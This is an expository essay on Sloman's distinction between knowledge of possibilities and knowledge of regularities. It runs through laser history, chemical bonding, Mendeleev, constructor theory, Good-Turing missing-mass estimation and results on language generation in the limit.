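# Do Intelligent Machines Need to Represent What Is Possible, or Only What Regularly Happens?

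## The difference between possible, probable and actual

Machine learning is mostly a search for regularities, which are patterns in what a system has observed, such as how often something occurs or what tends to follow it. Knowing what regularly happens is different from knowing what can happen, because some things are possible but have never occurred. The philosopher Aaron Sloman (1978) argued in *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* that scientists need some grasp of what can happen before they can look for regularities, and that the same will be true of machines that learn and plan.

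The laser is one of his examples. Einstein realised in 1916 that radiation could stimulate matter to emit more radiation. Matter usually absorbs more than it emits, so amplifying light this way requires a "population inversion", with more atoms in a high-energy state than in a low one. Charles Townes and his student James Gordon got the effect to work with microwaves in ammonia gas in 1954, and called the device a maser. In 1957 Townes set out the requirements for doing the same with light: a material whose energy levels could be inverted, a means of inverting them, and a cavity in which the light could oscillate. His brother-in-law Arthur Schawlow suggested two parallel mirrors for the cavity, and they published the analysis in December 1958. A graduate student, Gordon Gould, had already recorded a similar design in a notarised notebook. Hecht writes in *The Discovery of the Laser* that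 none of them was close to a working laser. The American Institute of Physics lists five groups that tried to build one after the 1958 paper, and Theodore Maiman built the first on 16 May 1960, using a small ruby rod inside a photographic flashlamp.

No lasers existed in 1958, so no count of past lasers could have suggested one. Other records did help, since experiments in the 1920s had confirmed stimulated emission and the maser was a working precedent. The theorists added a way to combine known parts into a case nobody had met. They also got a detail wrong when Schawlow publicly dismissed pink ruby as too inefficient. Maiman measured its fluorescence and found it close to 100% efficient.

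### Form and contents

Sloman divides factual knowledge into knowledge of the world's *form* and knowledge of its *contents*. Knowledge of form covers what sorts of things are possible or impossible, and how or why. Knowledge of contents covers the particular objects, events and states of affairs that exist or existed at some place and time. For example, it is a fact about form that light can be amplified by stimulated emission, and a fact about contents that a ruby rod flashed in a California laboratory one day in May. Sloman considers physics more concerned with form, and astronomy perhaps more concerned with contents.

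People learn about form through particular cases, and they understand a particular case by classing it under some idea of what kinds of things there can be. For example, a chemist who splits a sample of water into hydrogen and oxygen is interested in the sample only because it shows that water can be split, which refutes the theory that water is an element. Sloman wanted intelligent machines to have both aims.

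### Conceivable, really possible, probable, actual

Sloman calls a thing *conceivable* only if it has a consistent description in some language or notation, such as a diagram or chemical formula. Feeling that one has imagined it is not enough. People may feel that they can conceive of the set of all sets that do not contain themselves, but the description contradicts itself, since that set would contain itself exactly when it did not. A thing is *really possible* if it can exist or occur in the world. Establishing this takes some investigation of the world, whereas checking a description can settle whether something is conceivable.

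Sloman's illustration is an element with atomic number 325, meaning 325 protons in each nucleus. The phrase is consistent, but analysing it cannot show whether such an atom could exist. The heaviest element made so far is oganesson, number 118. *The quest for superheavy elements and the limit of the periodic table*, by Smits, Düllmann and colleagues, treats the heaviest bound nucleus and the heaviest bound atom as open questions. Long searches for elements 119 and 120 had found neither when they wrote. The Russian press report *Российские ученые запланировали синтез 119-го элемента на 2027 год* (Взгляд, 2026) quotes the director of the nuclear research institute at Dubna as saying that a four-month experiment has not yet shown whether 119 exists. His team will try again from April to August 2027.

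Failing to detect element 119 does not prove that it is impossible. As Smits and colleagues explain, a new nucleus has to survive for about a microsecond to reach the detector. One that broke up sooner would have existed without being recorded.

*Probable* refers to how often a thing happens, or how likely it is, in given conditions. In Sloman's example, people who know only that rain is possible can stay dry by taking a waterproof covering whenever they go out. They can even build tanks to catch water without knowing how often it rains. So knowing only that something is possible can guide action. But frequencies can still matter, and Sloman implicitly concedes part of this, since the tanks are worth building only if people need the water enough and have time and materials to spare. A coat is cheap enough to take just in case, but someone about to spend a year's income on a reservoir would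 want to know whether it rains weekly or once a century.

A probability can also express confidence that something is possible, which is easy to confuse with a forecast of how often it will happen. Smits and colleagues describe an analysis that combined eleven models of nuclear mass to estimate, for each combination of protons and neutrons, the probability that such a nucleus exists, in the sense that it can hold together.

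Something is *actual* if it exists or occurs at some time. In Sloman's example, somebody could paint ten drugged alligators with red and yellow stripes and pile them into his bath, so this is possible, but it may well never be actual.

### Why one case is enough for a possibility and never enough for a law

One actual case is enough to establish that something is really possible. After Maiman's laser worked in May 1960, no experiment could show that lasers were impossible. Physicists may redescribe what happened as their concepts change, and they may worry that they misread the instruments, which is why Maiman ran further tests before announcing anything. Repetition guards against such misreadings, but Sloman thinks that once the case is secure, mere repetition adds no further support. Knowing that something is possible is also useful in itself. Within three weeks of the news, the contractor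 that employed Gould had built its own ruby laser with the help of press reports, even though they pictured a different design from the one that had worked.

Sloman reads a law as a limit on what is possible. If it is a law that all X's are Y's, then nothing can be an X without being a Y. However many X's have turned out to be Y's, the next may not, and then the law needs revising. The physicists David Deutsch and Chiara Marletto have since built a research programme on a related idea. Physics World's *Not everything that can happen does happen* describes their constructor theory, an attempt to restate the laws of physics as statements about what is and is not possible. Marletto gives the example of a lifeboat on a ship that never sinks, which is still a lifeboat because it could have been used to save people.

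That leaves claims of possibility for which there is no instance yet, such as the laser in 1958. Sloman accepts them tentatively when they meet two conditions. The thing must have a consistent description in terms that have already proved useful for describing what is actual, and no well-established law may rule it out. The laser met both conditions. They may leave other cases undecided, such as a three-minute mile run by a normal human being trained from birth. Sloman does not define real possibility by these conditions, because it would then depend on what people currently believe.

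Other philosophers tie possibility more closely to evidence. Norton, an empiricist philosopher of science, holds that what is possible is what our evidence positively allows. He and Sloman seem to differ about element 325. Sloman would say that there is a fact about whether it can exist, though nobody has found it out yet, while on Norton's account we can say little about its possibility beyond what the evidence supports. For the design of learning machines, the gap between the two views is smaller than it looks, because on either view a judgement of possibility draws on more than a count of the thing in question. In 1958, for example, the evidence for lasers consisted of masers, spectroscopy and theory, and included no count of lasers.

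Sloman's main claim, which he draws from the idea of laws as limits, is that investigators must grasp possibilities before they can search for the laws and correlations that relate them. An investigator who wants to know whether 90% of X's are Y's must already be able to recognise an X that is not a Y. Boyle's law relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, and Sloman thinks discovering the law was less profound than inventing the concepts of pressure and volume had been.

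The argument is sound, but it shows only that counting requires categories, not that whoever counts needs any notion of cases outside them. Sloman himself allows that people and other animals may have primitive kinds of learning in which the learner acquires and uses information without ever understanding a question.

His case for planners is separate, and to my-eye-level common sense it is the stronger one.

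Opening a window requires understanding how the window and its catch can move. An engineer designing a new device has to think of a kind of thing before anyone knows of an instance, and Sloman writes that an intelligent planning system "may also need" to do this. He shows that the ability would be useful but leaves open how much planning could be done without it.

### The same distinctions in machine learning

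A learning system learns from examples called *training data*. Many systems use these examples to form a *probability distribution*, which assigns each outcome a probability, with all the probabilities adding up to one. The *support* of the distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability greater than zero.

Suppose a system has records of 1,000 days in a desert, all of them dry. If it sets each probability equal to the observed frequency, rain gets 0/1,000, and the system treats rain as impossible. An old remedy is to add one to the count of every outcome before calculating the frequencies. With two outcomes, dry and rain, the probability of rain becomes (0 + 1)/(1,000 + 2), or about one in a thousand. The system now treats rain as possible, but only because its builder listed rain as an outcome. It still assigns no probability to snow, which the builder did not list.

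The *hypothesis space* is the set of hypotheses a learner could in principle adopt, fixed before the data arrive. If the desert system assumes that every day has the same chance of rain, independent of the day before, its hypotheses are the possible values of that chance. "It rains every 1,001st day" is not among them, so no data will lead the system to it. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations to others that fit the data equally well. Adding one to each count is a small example, because it pulls the estimate towards even odds.

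Wilson and Izmailov, in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020), argue that how well a model generalises depends largely on its support and its inductive biases. They apply "support" one level up, to hypotheses and whole datasets instead of single outcomes. The support should be wide enough to take in any hypothesis one believes possible, even an unlikely one, and the biases should reflect which hypotheses are likely for the problem at hand. A model whose support leaves out the truth will settle on a wrong answer. With the truth inside its support but poor biases, it will learn inefficiently. The first failure follows from Bayes' rule for updating the probability of a hypothesis *h* on data *d*:

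P(*h* | *d*) = P(*h*) × P(*d* | *h*) / P(*d*)

If P(*h*) is zero at the start, it stays zero whatever the data.

So probability theory can already distinguish the impossible from the unlikely, but only weakly. A system can give every outcome some probability, and then its support excludes nothing, not even a lump of wood spontaneously turning into gold. The support also reflects what the model allows, which may be more or less than what is possible in the world.

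### Three questions in one

Sloman's thesis bundles together questions that could have different answers.

Any system with a probability distribution already represents possibilities in a weak sense, through the distribution's support. The dispute is about cases unlike those in the training data. In a preface to the online edition of his book, last updated in 2019, Sloman wrote that the successes of statistical learning, including deep learning, are "all narrowly bounded by the data used", whereas people extrapolate from theories that generate new cases. By his own reasoning about laws, one clear counterexample would refute this universal claim.

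A system that represents only a probability distribution, with no separate record of what is possible, has one number for each outcome. A very low number may mean that the outcome is rare, unfamiliar or impossible. Rain in a desert and wood turning into gold could get the same number, although only the rain is worth preparing for.

A representation of what is possible is *explicit*, as I use the word here, if the system can inspect, alter and search it separately from its estimates of how often things happen. It is *implicit* if it shapes the system's outputs, or an observer can read it off the system's internal states, but the system does not handle it as a separate object. Sloman grants that much human knowledge is implicit. For example, a listener can recognise a composer's style without being able to describe the features that identify it. But he argues that making knowledge explicit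 gives more power to explore. Once geometers had written down axioms for space, they could change an axiom and work out what followed, and they invented non-Euclidean geometries this way without having to encounter one first.

An explicit representation can be a diagram or a program as well as a sentence. In a 1996 paper, *Actual Possibilities*, Sloman suggests that using knowledge of what a particular thing can do is a more primitive ability than attaching the word "possibly" to a sentence. An animal or a machine might then know a great deal about how a window can move without storing that knowledge as statements. A network might even have separate internal signals for the impossible and the rare, and so distinguish possibility from frequency, yet have no way to search through the cases it treats as possible.

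## How a theory yields cases nobody has observed

Sloman thinks much of the best science works like the geometers' experiments with axioms. A scientist specifies some elements and some rules for combining them, and the possible combinations include cases nobody has observed. He treats this as a distinct kind of explanation. It answers the question "How is X possible?" with a theory that *generates* X, meaning that a description of X can be validly derived from the theory. A grammar explains in this sense how people can understand a sentence nobody has uttered before, and a computer program explains the possibility of any behaviour it can produce.

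Philosophers such as Karl Popper and Carl Hempel had already described explanation as deduction, in which a sentence stating the fact follows logically from the theory. Sloman keeps the deduction but drops the restriction to sentences. The theory can be a set of diagrams or a program, and a derivation can rearrange a diagram by rules that guarantee the result still represents something. Chemists do this when they draw two hydrogen molecules and an oxygen molecule, then rearrange the lines to get two water molecules.

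A theory can generate the right cases and still be false. One of Sloman's examples is the ancient theory of epicycles, which described the planets' irregular paths as combinations of regular circular motions. It showed how such paths *might* be possible, but astronomers later found that they come about in another way. *How to Explain How-Possibly* distinguishes demonstrating that something is possible from explaining how it is possible. A working laser demonstrates that lasers are possible, even to someone who has no idea how it works.

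### Deriving molecules from three numbers

Sloman mentions the theory of chemical bonds as an example but does not work through it. In its simplest form, each kind of atom has a fixed number of bonds: four for carbon, two for oxygen and one for hydrogen. A molecule is a group of atoms joined in one piece with every bond in use. Which molecules can have the formula C₂H₆O, with two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and one oxygen?

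The atoms have (2 × 4) + (6 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 16 bond ends in total, and each bond uses two, so there are eight bonds. Connecting nine atoms takes at least eight bonds, so none are left over for a ring or a double bond, and every bond must be single.

A hydrogen atom has only one bond, so it can hang off the structure but cannot link two other atoms. The two carbons and the oxygen must therefore hold together by themselves, which means they form a row. The oxygen is either at an end of the row or in the middle:

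- C–C–O
- C–O–C

Hydrogens then fill the remaining bonds on each atom. With oxygen at the end of the row, the end carbon takes three hydrogens, the middle carbon two and the oxygen one, giving CH₃–CH₂–OH, which is ethanol, the alcohol in drinks. With oxygen in the middle, each carbon takes three hydrogens and the oxygen none, giving CH₃–O–CH₃, or dimethyl ether. Both use exactly six hydrogens, and there is no third arrangement. The two substances are quite different. Ethanol boils at 78 °C and dimethyl ether at −24 °C.

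For C₃H₈O there are 22 bond ends, so 11 bonds for 12 atoms, and again every bond is single and there are no rings. Three carbons and an oxygen can join up either in a row of four or with one atom in the centre and the other three around it. In a row, the oxygen can be at an end or one place in from the end. (The remaining two positions give the same rows read backwards.) Oxygen cannot be the central atom, because it would need three bonds, so if there is a centre it is a carbon and the oxygen is one of the three atoms around it. That makes three structures:

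- CH₃–CH₂–CH₂–OH, propan-1-ol
- CH₃–O–CH₂–CH₃, methoxyethane
- CH₃–CH(OH)–CH₃, propan-2-ol, sold as rubbing alcohol

Suppose a chemist knows of only methane, water, ethanol and propan-1-ol. All four obey the bonding rules, which is a regularity in what she has observed. To infer that dimethyl ether is possible, she must also assume that any compound that obeys the rules is possible, which goes beyond what she has observed. The four compounds also fit a stricter rule, that every oxygen is attached to at least one hydrogen. If that were a law of nature, dimethyl ether could not exist. So she has to decide which regularities are real limits, and then treat everything within those limits as possible until something shows otherwise.

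The number of cases grows quickly once she has taken that step. The formula C₂₀H₄₂ has 366,319 structures, even if mirror images are counted as one, and nobody has made more than a small fraction of them.

### Comparing theories of what is possible

Besides requiring valid derivations, Sloman gives nine criteria for comparing theories of this kind. One is that the theory should be *definite*, so that it is clear what it explains and what it does not. The bonding rules meet this criterion well, since anyone can check a diagram by counting its lines.

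A theory should also be *general*, which means covering many different possibilities, preferably including some that nobody knew about when the theory was invented. But Sloman adds that it should not explain too much, and the bonding rules do. They allow a chain of a hundred oxygen atoms with a hydrogen at each end. Hydrogen peroxide, which has two oxygens, is used as a bleach, but the version with three soon falls apart, and no chemist expects to isolate the one with a hundred. Allowing something impossible is called *overgeneration*. The rules also *undergenerate*, or leave out things that are possible. They exclude carbon monoxide, because its one oxygen forms only two bonds and its carbon needs four, yet the gas exists.

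Carbon monoxide also counts against the rules under the criterion of *plausibility*, which requires that a theory not contradict known facts. Chemists kept the rules anyway and treated the gas as a special case. Sloman would not necessarily object, since he wants people to use this criterion with discretion.

*Fine structure* is the amount of detail in the cases a theory generates. The bonding rules specify which atom is attached to which, but they don't give boiling points or distinguish a molecule from its mirror image. In 1874 Jacobus van 't Hoff and Joseph Le Bel independently proposed that carbon's four bonds point towards the corners of a tetrahedron, which allowed the theory to generate mirror-image forms as separate cases. The rules were therefore *extendable*, a criterion that Sloman says one can apply only in retrospect.

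A theory should be *non-circular*, meaning that it doesn't assume possibilities of essentially the same kind as those it explains. The rules meet this standard because atoms and their numbers of bonds are simpler than molecules, though the rules don't explain why carbon forms four bonds. A theory should also be *rigorous*, with steps explicit enough for other people to check. The derivations above are explicit enough for a short program to carry out. The rules are also *economical*, since they rely almost entirely on three numbers.

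The last criterion, *heuristic power*, is harder to define. Roughly, the theory's concepts should make it easy to notice gaps and errors and to see which evidence matters. Suppose a laboratory reports a molecule with the formula C₂H₇O. Its atoms would have 17 bond ends, an odd number, so they cannot all pair up, and the chemist knows to check the analysis before looking for the structure. Economy and heuristic power can conflict. Sloman's example is the attempt by Frege, Russell and Whitehead to rebuild mathematics from a few logical axioms, which is very economical but useless to a working mathematician. He gives no general rule for weighing one criterion against another.

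### Mendeleev's missing element

In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev published detailed predictions for an element that nobody had found. He had arranged the elements by atomic weight so that similar ones fell in the same group, which left a gap between silicon and tin. He called the missing element eka-silicon. Clemens Winkler discovered it in a silver ore in 1886 and named it germanium.

| Property | Mendeleev's prediction | Winkler's measurement |
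|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | 72 | 72.3 |
| Density of the element (g/cm³) | 5.5 | 5.47 |
| Density of its oxide (g/cm³) | 4.7 | 4.70 |
| Boiling point of its chloride | below 100 °C | 86 °C |
| Density of its chloride (g/cm³) | 1.9 | 1.89 |

By Sloman's criteria, this prediction is very definite, and it has far more fine structure than the bonding rules. The detail also helped identify the element. Winkler at first thought he had found a different missing element, a relative of antimony, until the measured properties could be compared with the predicted ones.

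The periodic table is a weaker explanation. Mendeleev had no mechanism, and he got his numbers for missing elements from trends among their neighbours. The atomic weights of silicon and tin, for example, were about 28 and 118, which average 73. This slightly weakens any sharp contrast between learning regularities and representing possibilities, because a regularity supplied nearly all the detail about an unobserved case. But the trends did not supply the idea that an element could exist where the table had an empty place.

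That idea could also mislead. Mendeleev later proposed an element lighter than hydrogen, with an atomic weight of about 0.4, but no such element exists. His 1871 table also had no group for argon and its relatives, which chemists discovered in the 1890s. The theory that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons corrected both faults. Elements are now numbered by their protons, so nothing comes before hydrogen, which has one, and exactly one element comes between gallium, with 31, and arsenic, with 33. The arrangement of the electrons accounts for argon's group. Sloman uses the same two theories to illustrate fine structure. He thinks it is good to explain that there can be different elements, but better to explain why they have the particular similarities and differences that the periodic table records.

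### Can a theory of possibilities be refuted?

If nobody had ever found germanium, Mendeleev could still have maintained that such an element was possible. "X never occurs" does not entail "X is impossible", so repeated failure to find X cannot refute a theory whose only claims are about what is possible. Popper held that some conceivable observation must be able to refute a scientific theory. According to Sloman, Popper classed theories that fail this test as metaphysics, but accepted that people can discuss them rationally and that they may stimulate scientific work.

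Sloman accepts the logical point but thinks it matters less than Popper believed. Newton's mechanics entails that a large body passing near the Earth could pull it out of its orbit. This has not happened, but nobody counts that against the theory. Similarly, a psychological theory may imply that a person could count backwards from ninety-nine to the tune of "Silent Night", and the theory is no weaker if nobody ever does.

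Sloman thinks evidence can still count for or against such theories. If someone observes a new kind of case after a theory has generated it, the theory gains support, even though it never specified that the case would occur. Repeated failure to find or create such a case does not disprove the theory, but does "reduce its credit". If two theories explain the same possibilities, he prefers the one that also explains more impossibilities and allows more predictions.

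This reply is reasonable but depends heavily on the warning against explaining too much. A theory that allows everything would never be refuted, and every new discovery would seem to support it. The only evidence against it would be the many cases that people had looked for and failed to find. But a failed search is weak evidence unless the search would probably have succeeded if the thing were possible. The search for element 119 has this problem.

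Few scientific theories consist only of claims about what is possible. Even if such claims cannot be refuted on their own, a theory can be refuted through the cases it excludes and the details it assigns to the cases it allows. Mendeleev claimed that an element could fill the gap below silicon, and also that any element there would have an atomic weight of about 72. If germanium, the element that filled the gap, had weighed 90, he would have been wrong. The bonding rules excluded carbon atoms with only three bonds, but in 1900 Moses Gomberg reported a compound that had one. Chemists eventually accepted his finding and had to revise the rule.

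Sloman's underlying disagreement with Popper is about the role of reason in science. He reads Popper as confining it to choosing among hypotheses that scientists can already express. Sloman thinks there are also rational ways to extend a language so that it can express new hypotheses, and he regards the criteria above as part of that. He admits he has no theory of how people form the new concepts.

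Stephen Stich's review, *Aaron Sloman, The Computer Revolution in Philosophy (1981)*, disputed Sloman's claim that explanations of possibilities are a core part of science even when nobody can falsify them. Hofstadter's *Book Review* (1980), in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, criticised the chapter that makes this claim. In 2014 Sloman put Stich's review online with a written reply, so he evidently still thought the question was open.

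### A physics of possible and impossible tasks

Deutsch and Marletto go further than Sloman with constructor theory. In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch (2012) proposed expressing all fundamental scientific theories as statements about which physical transformations can be caused to happen and which cannot. Physicists usually start from the state of a system at some moment and use laws of motion to work out what happens next. Deutsch proposed treating the statements about possibility as more fundamental and requiring the laws of motion to conform to them.

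The theory's basic unit is a *task*, a list of input states paired with the output states they should become. Flipping a bit is a task with two pairs, 0 → 1 and 1 → 0. A *constructor* is anything that can carry out a task and remain able to do it again, as a catalyst does in a chemical reaction. A task is possible if the laws of physics set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a constructor could perform it, and impossible otherwise.

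This notion of possibility is stricter than Sloman's, which requires only one secure case. In constructor theory, a single occurrence shows only that the laws of motion permit the process, and Marletto's *Constructor Theory of Thermodynamics (2016)* treats this difference as central. For example, a machine can repeatedly turn work into heat by stirring, but no machine can turn heat back into work with no other effect, even though the laws governing the individual molecules work equally well in reverse. Because constructor theory defines possibility through repeatable devices, it can state this irreversibility exactly and without using probability. *Constructor Theory of Information (2014)* even excludes probability from the fundamental laws.

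One principle of constructor theory resembles the rules for building molecules. *Tests of constructor theory* (Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral, 2026) proposes as a law that any combination of possible tasks is also a possible task. Someone who knows that two tasks are possible can therefore infer that their combination is possible before anyone has performed it. The principle would be refuted if two possible tasks had a combination that no constructor could perform beyond some fixed accuracy.

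Since 2012, proponents of constructor theory have extended it to information, probability, thermodynamics and life. Its fundamental laws do not mention time, so the theory must express change and duration in some other way. Deutsch and Marletto (2025) address this problem in *Constructor theory of time*.

An obvious objection to constructor theory is that it only restates existing physics. *Constructor Theory of Probability (2015)* replies that the theory's principles are proposed laws in their own right. *Counterfactuals in Macroscopic Quantum Physics (2025)* contrasts the theory with resource theories, which take the existing laws of motion as given and work out what can be done under them. Proposing new laws answers the objection only if those laws change what physicists should expect to observe.

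The best-known test would place two tiny masses each in a quantum superposition of two positions and let them interact only through gravity. If they became entangled, then according to a theorem in constructor theory, gravity could not be classical. It would need at least two properties that nobody can measure together with unlimited precision. The theorem assumes locality, which rules out action at a distance, and the interoperability of information, a principle which implies, for instance, that two systems able to hold one bit each can hold two bits together.

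Nobody has yet performed this experiment, although one team has simulated it using quantum bits to represent the masses and gravity. The experiment would be a rather indirect test of constructor theory. Marletto and colleagues acknowledge that existing approaches to quantum gravity already predict the entanglement, so finding it would not show that constructor theory in particular is correct. If the masses stayed unentangled, gravity might be classical, current theories of quantum gravity might be inadequate, or one of the theorem's assumptions might be false. Marletto and colleagues argue that their version of the reasoning is still useful because it would rule out even classical theories of gravity that nobody has thought of yet, as long as those theories satisfy its assumptions.

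Some physicists doubt even that entanglement would show gravity to be non-classical. Michael Hall and Marcel Reginatto have described a model in which a classical system can entangle two quantum ones. If the theorem is right, their model must violate one of its assumptions or define "classical" differently. In that case, the two sides disagree about whether gravity must satisfy those assumptions.

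## What examples alone can and cannot establish

The rules of chemical bonding let a chemist treat dimethyl ether as possible without having seen it. A learner with no such theory has only its examples, so it faces the *zero-count problem* of not being able to tell whether a missing case is impossible or just hasn't appeared yet.

Suppose a naturalist traps 1,000 moths and none of them is blue. If blue moths do not exist, she was certain to get this result. If one moth in 10,000 is blue, she still had a 90% chance of getting it, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is about 0.90. Her catch therefore barely favours one explanation over the other. It does count heavily against blue moths being common. If one in a hundred were blue, the chance of catching none would be about 1 in 23,000. But however many moths she traps, there is some rate low enough that catching no blue ones would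 be unsurprising. (The same arithmetic limits what a clean test record can show about a machine's failure rate.)

Raw frequencies hide the problem by leaving no probability for kinds not yet observed. The desert example showed this, and *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) makes the same point.

### Estimating how much is unseen

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, while trying to break the Enigma cipher. They wanted the *missing mass*, which is the total probability of every kind that has not appeared in the sample. Their estimate, which Good published in 1953, is very simple:

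missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

If 40 species appear just once among the naturalist's 1,000 moths, the estimate is 40/1,000, so about 4% of the next moths she catches should belong to species she has not caught before.

This works because the next moth is compared with the catch in almost the same way that a randomly chosen moth from the catch can be compared with the other 999. The chosen moth's species is missing from the others only if it appeared once in the full catch, which is true of 40 moths in 1,000. The next moth should therefore be new at a rate of nearly 4%. If *p* is the probability of each species, the expected missing mass after *n* observations is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ over all species. The average value of the estimate is the same sum with *n* − 1 in place of *n*, and the two differ by at most 1/*n*.

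A single estimate can still be inaccurate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error for *n* observations at about 0.61/*n* to 0.62/*n*. With 1,000 observations, the typical error can be up to 2.5 percentage points.

The estimate also cannot separate impossible species from possible but unsampled ones, because an impossible species has *p* = 0 and adds nothing to the sum. The naturalist could add blue moths and eagle-sized moths to her list of species to look for, and the estimate would still be 4%. She couldn't tell from it whether either of them is part of that 4%. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) similarly criticizes the many results on missing mass for covering only the total and not the probability of each unseen outcome.

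Sometimes it is enough to estimate the missing mass, the total probability of everything unseen. Geneticists use it to work out how many more genomes they must sequence to capture a given share of genetic variation, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). The estimate is less useful for the desert record of 1,000 dry days. No kind of day appears exactly once in that record, so the estimated missing mass is zero and rain again looks impossible. If the true chance of rain is 1 in 10,000, an estimate of zero is wrong by only a hundredth of a percentage point, but anyone deciding whether to prepare for rain would care about the ratio of the estimate to the true chance. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof by Mossel and Ohannessian that no estimator gets this ratio right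 for every distribution, however large the sample.

### A game without probabilities

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that observations are random draws from a fixed source. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, asked what a learner can do without any such assumption.

A *language* here means any infinite set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or the even numbers. The game starts with a list of candidate languages, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, which may be infinitely long. An adversary secretly picks one of them, called K, and reveals its members one at a time. The adversary may use any order and repeat strings, but must eventually reveal every member of K.

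After each string, the algorithm outputs a string of its own. It *generates in the limit* if, from some point on, every output is a member of K that the adversary has not yet revealed. The algorithm can check whether a string belongs to a given candidate but not whether it belongs to K, and it gets no feedback on its outputs. Frequencies don't help either, because the adversary controls them.

In 1967 Mark Gold studied a harder version of the game, in which the algorithm must eventually settle on the correct language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use sets of evenly spaced integers to show why the algorithm can fail, but a smaller collection is enough. Let the candidates be the set of all integers and, for each integer *a*, the set of integers from *a* upwards.

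The adversary starts by revealing 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The algorithm must eventually guess "0 upwards", or it would fail if that were the answer. The adversary then reveals −1 and goes on counting up until the algorithm guesses "−1 upwards", then reveals −2, and so on. If the algorithm ever stops changing its guess, the adversary keeps counting up, and the algorithm has failed on the language that starts at the lowest number revealed. If it never stops, the adversary ends up revealing every integer, so K was the set of all integers and the algorithm has guessed wrong infinitely often.

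Generating from the same collection is easy. The algorithm adds one to the largest example so far and outputs the result, which belongs to every candidate that fits the examples. It can do this without determining where K begins.

In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections of languages an algorithm can identify from examples alone, and they are very limited. Even the collection of regular languages, which a machine with a fixed finite memory can recognise, is too rich. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation, by contrast, is possible for every countable list of candidate languages.

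### How the algorithm works

An algorithm may produce invalid strings forever if it always generates from the first candidate language on the list that contains all the examples so far. This can happen when a language that contains all of K and more comes before K on the list. Every example from K also belongs to the larger language, so no example will ever rule it out.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm therefore prefers smaller languages. A candidate is *consistent* if it contains every string revealed so far. It is *critical* if it is consistent and is also contained in every consistent candidate that comes before it in the list. At step *t* the algorithm does the following:

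1. Look at the first *t* candidates and discard the inconsistent ones.
2. Find the critical ones among those that remain.
3. Take the critical candidate furthest down the list.
4. Output its first member that neither side has produced yet.

Suppose the list begins like this:

- L₁: all positive integers
- L₂: multiples of 3
- L₃: even numbers
- L₄: multiples of 4
- L₅: all positive integers except multiples of 7

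The adversary has picked L₃, the even numbers, and reveals 12, 24, 8, 16 and 10.

| Step | Revealed | Consistent | Last critical | Output | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | L₁ | L₁ | 1 | no |
| 2 | 24 | L₁, L₂ | L₂ | 3 | no |
| 3 | 8 | L₁, L₃ | L₃ | 2 | yes |
| 4 | 16 | L₁, L₃, L₄ | L₄ | 4 | yes |
| 5 | 10 | L₁, L₃, L₅ | L₃ | 6 | yes |

At step 4 the algorithm uses the wrong language, but its output is valid because every multiple of 4 is even. At step 5 the number 10 rules out L₄. L₅ is consistent with the examples but not critical, since it contains odd numbers and so is not a subset of L₃. The algorithm therefore falls back to L₃.

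This always works. Some candidates before K in the list contain all of K, which does no harm. Each of the others lacks some member of K, and the adversary must eventually reveal that member, which rules the candidate out. Only finitely many candidates come before K, so eventually all the harmful ones are ruled out, and K is critical from then on. In the example, this happens at step 3, when 8 rules out the multiples of 3.

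Any critical candidate further down the list must then be a subset of K, because K is one of the consistent candidates before it. Once the algorithm checks enough of the list to include K, the last critical candidate is K or a subset of it, so every output is valid.

No program can compare two infinite sets member by member, so the computable version of the algorithm compares the candidates only up to some bound, and raises the bound as it searches for a string to output. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that each search ends.

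The algorithm does not indicate when its outputs have become reliable. It also cannot confirm that it has found K, since that would amount to identifying the language.

### The price of playing safe

Kleinberg and Mullainathan also discuss a list with two candidates, the set of all strings and the set of strings of even length. If the strings are made of the letters *a* and *b*, and the adversary has revealed *ab*, *ba* and *aabb*, the algorithm can safely output *bb* or *abab*, as it could have before seeing any examples, because these strings belong to both candidates.

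A similar result holds for any finite list of candidates. Suppose that any group of candidates sharing only finitely many strings shares at most seven. After eight different examples, the consistent candidates share at least those eight strings, so they must share infinitely many. The algorithm can generate from those shared strings forever without making a mistake.

But if K is the set of all strings, an algorithm that stays inside the overlap leaves out every string of odd length, such as *a*, *b* and *aba*. The share of K that remains depends on the maximum length counted. Of the 30 strings with one to four letters, 20 have even length. Of the 62 strings with one to five letters, still only 20 do. As the maximum length increases, the remaining share alternates between about two thirds and one third.

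In this example the loss is temporary. If K contains strings of odd length, the adversary must eventually reveal one, and the algorithm can then switch to generating all strings. But no fixed number of examples guarantees that this has happened. Until it does, *aba*, like the blue moth, may be excluded or may just not have come up. The algorithm keeps its output valid by not generating *aba* in the meantime.

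### Why full breadth is usually out of reach

For longer lists the loss can be permanent. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies a version of the game in which the examples are random draws from a distribution whose support is exactly K. The generator should be valid, meaning it cannot output anything outside K, and have full breadth, meaning it can output every member of K that was not among the examples. The probability that it has both properties should approach one as the number of examples grows.

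They proved that this is impossible for any collection that is not identifiable in Gold's sense, and most collections of interest are not. Roughly, if someone had a generator whose range matched K exactly, they could identify K by comparing that range with the candidates.

The only condition this first proof placed on the generator was that some procedure can decide whether a given string is a possible output. Language models that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time meet this condition, because one can multiply the probabilities a model gives to the string's successive tokens and check whether the product is zero.

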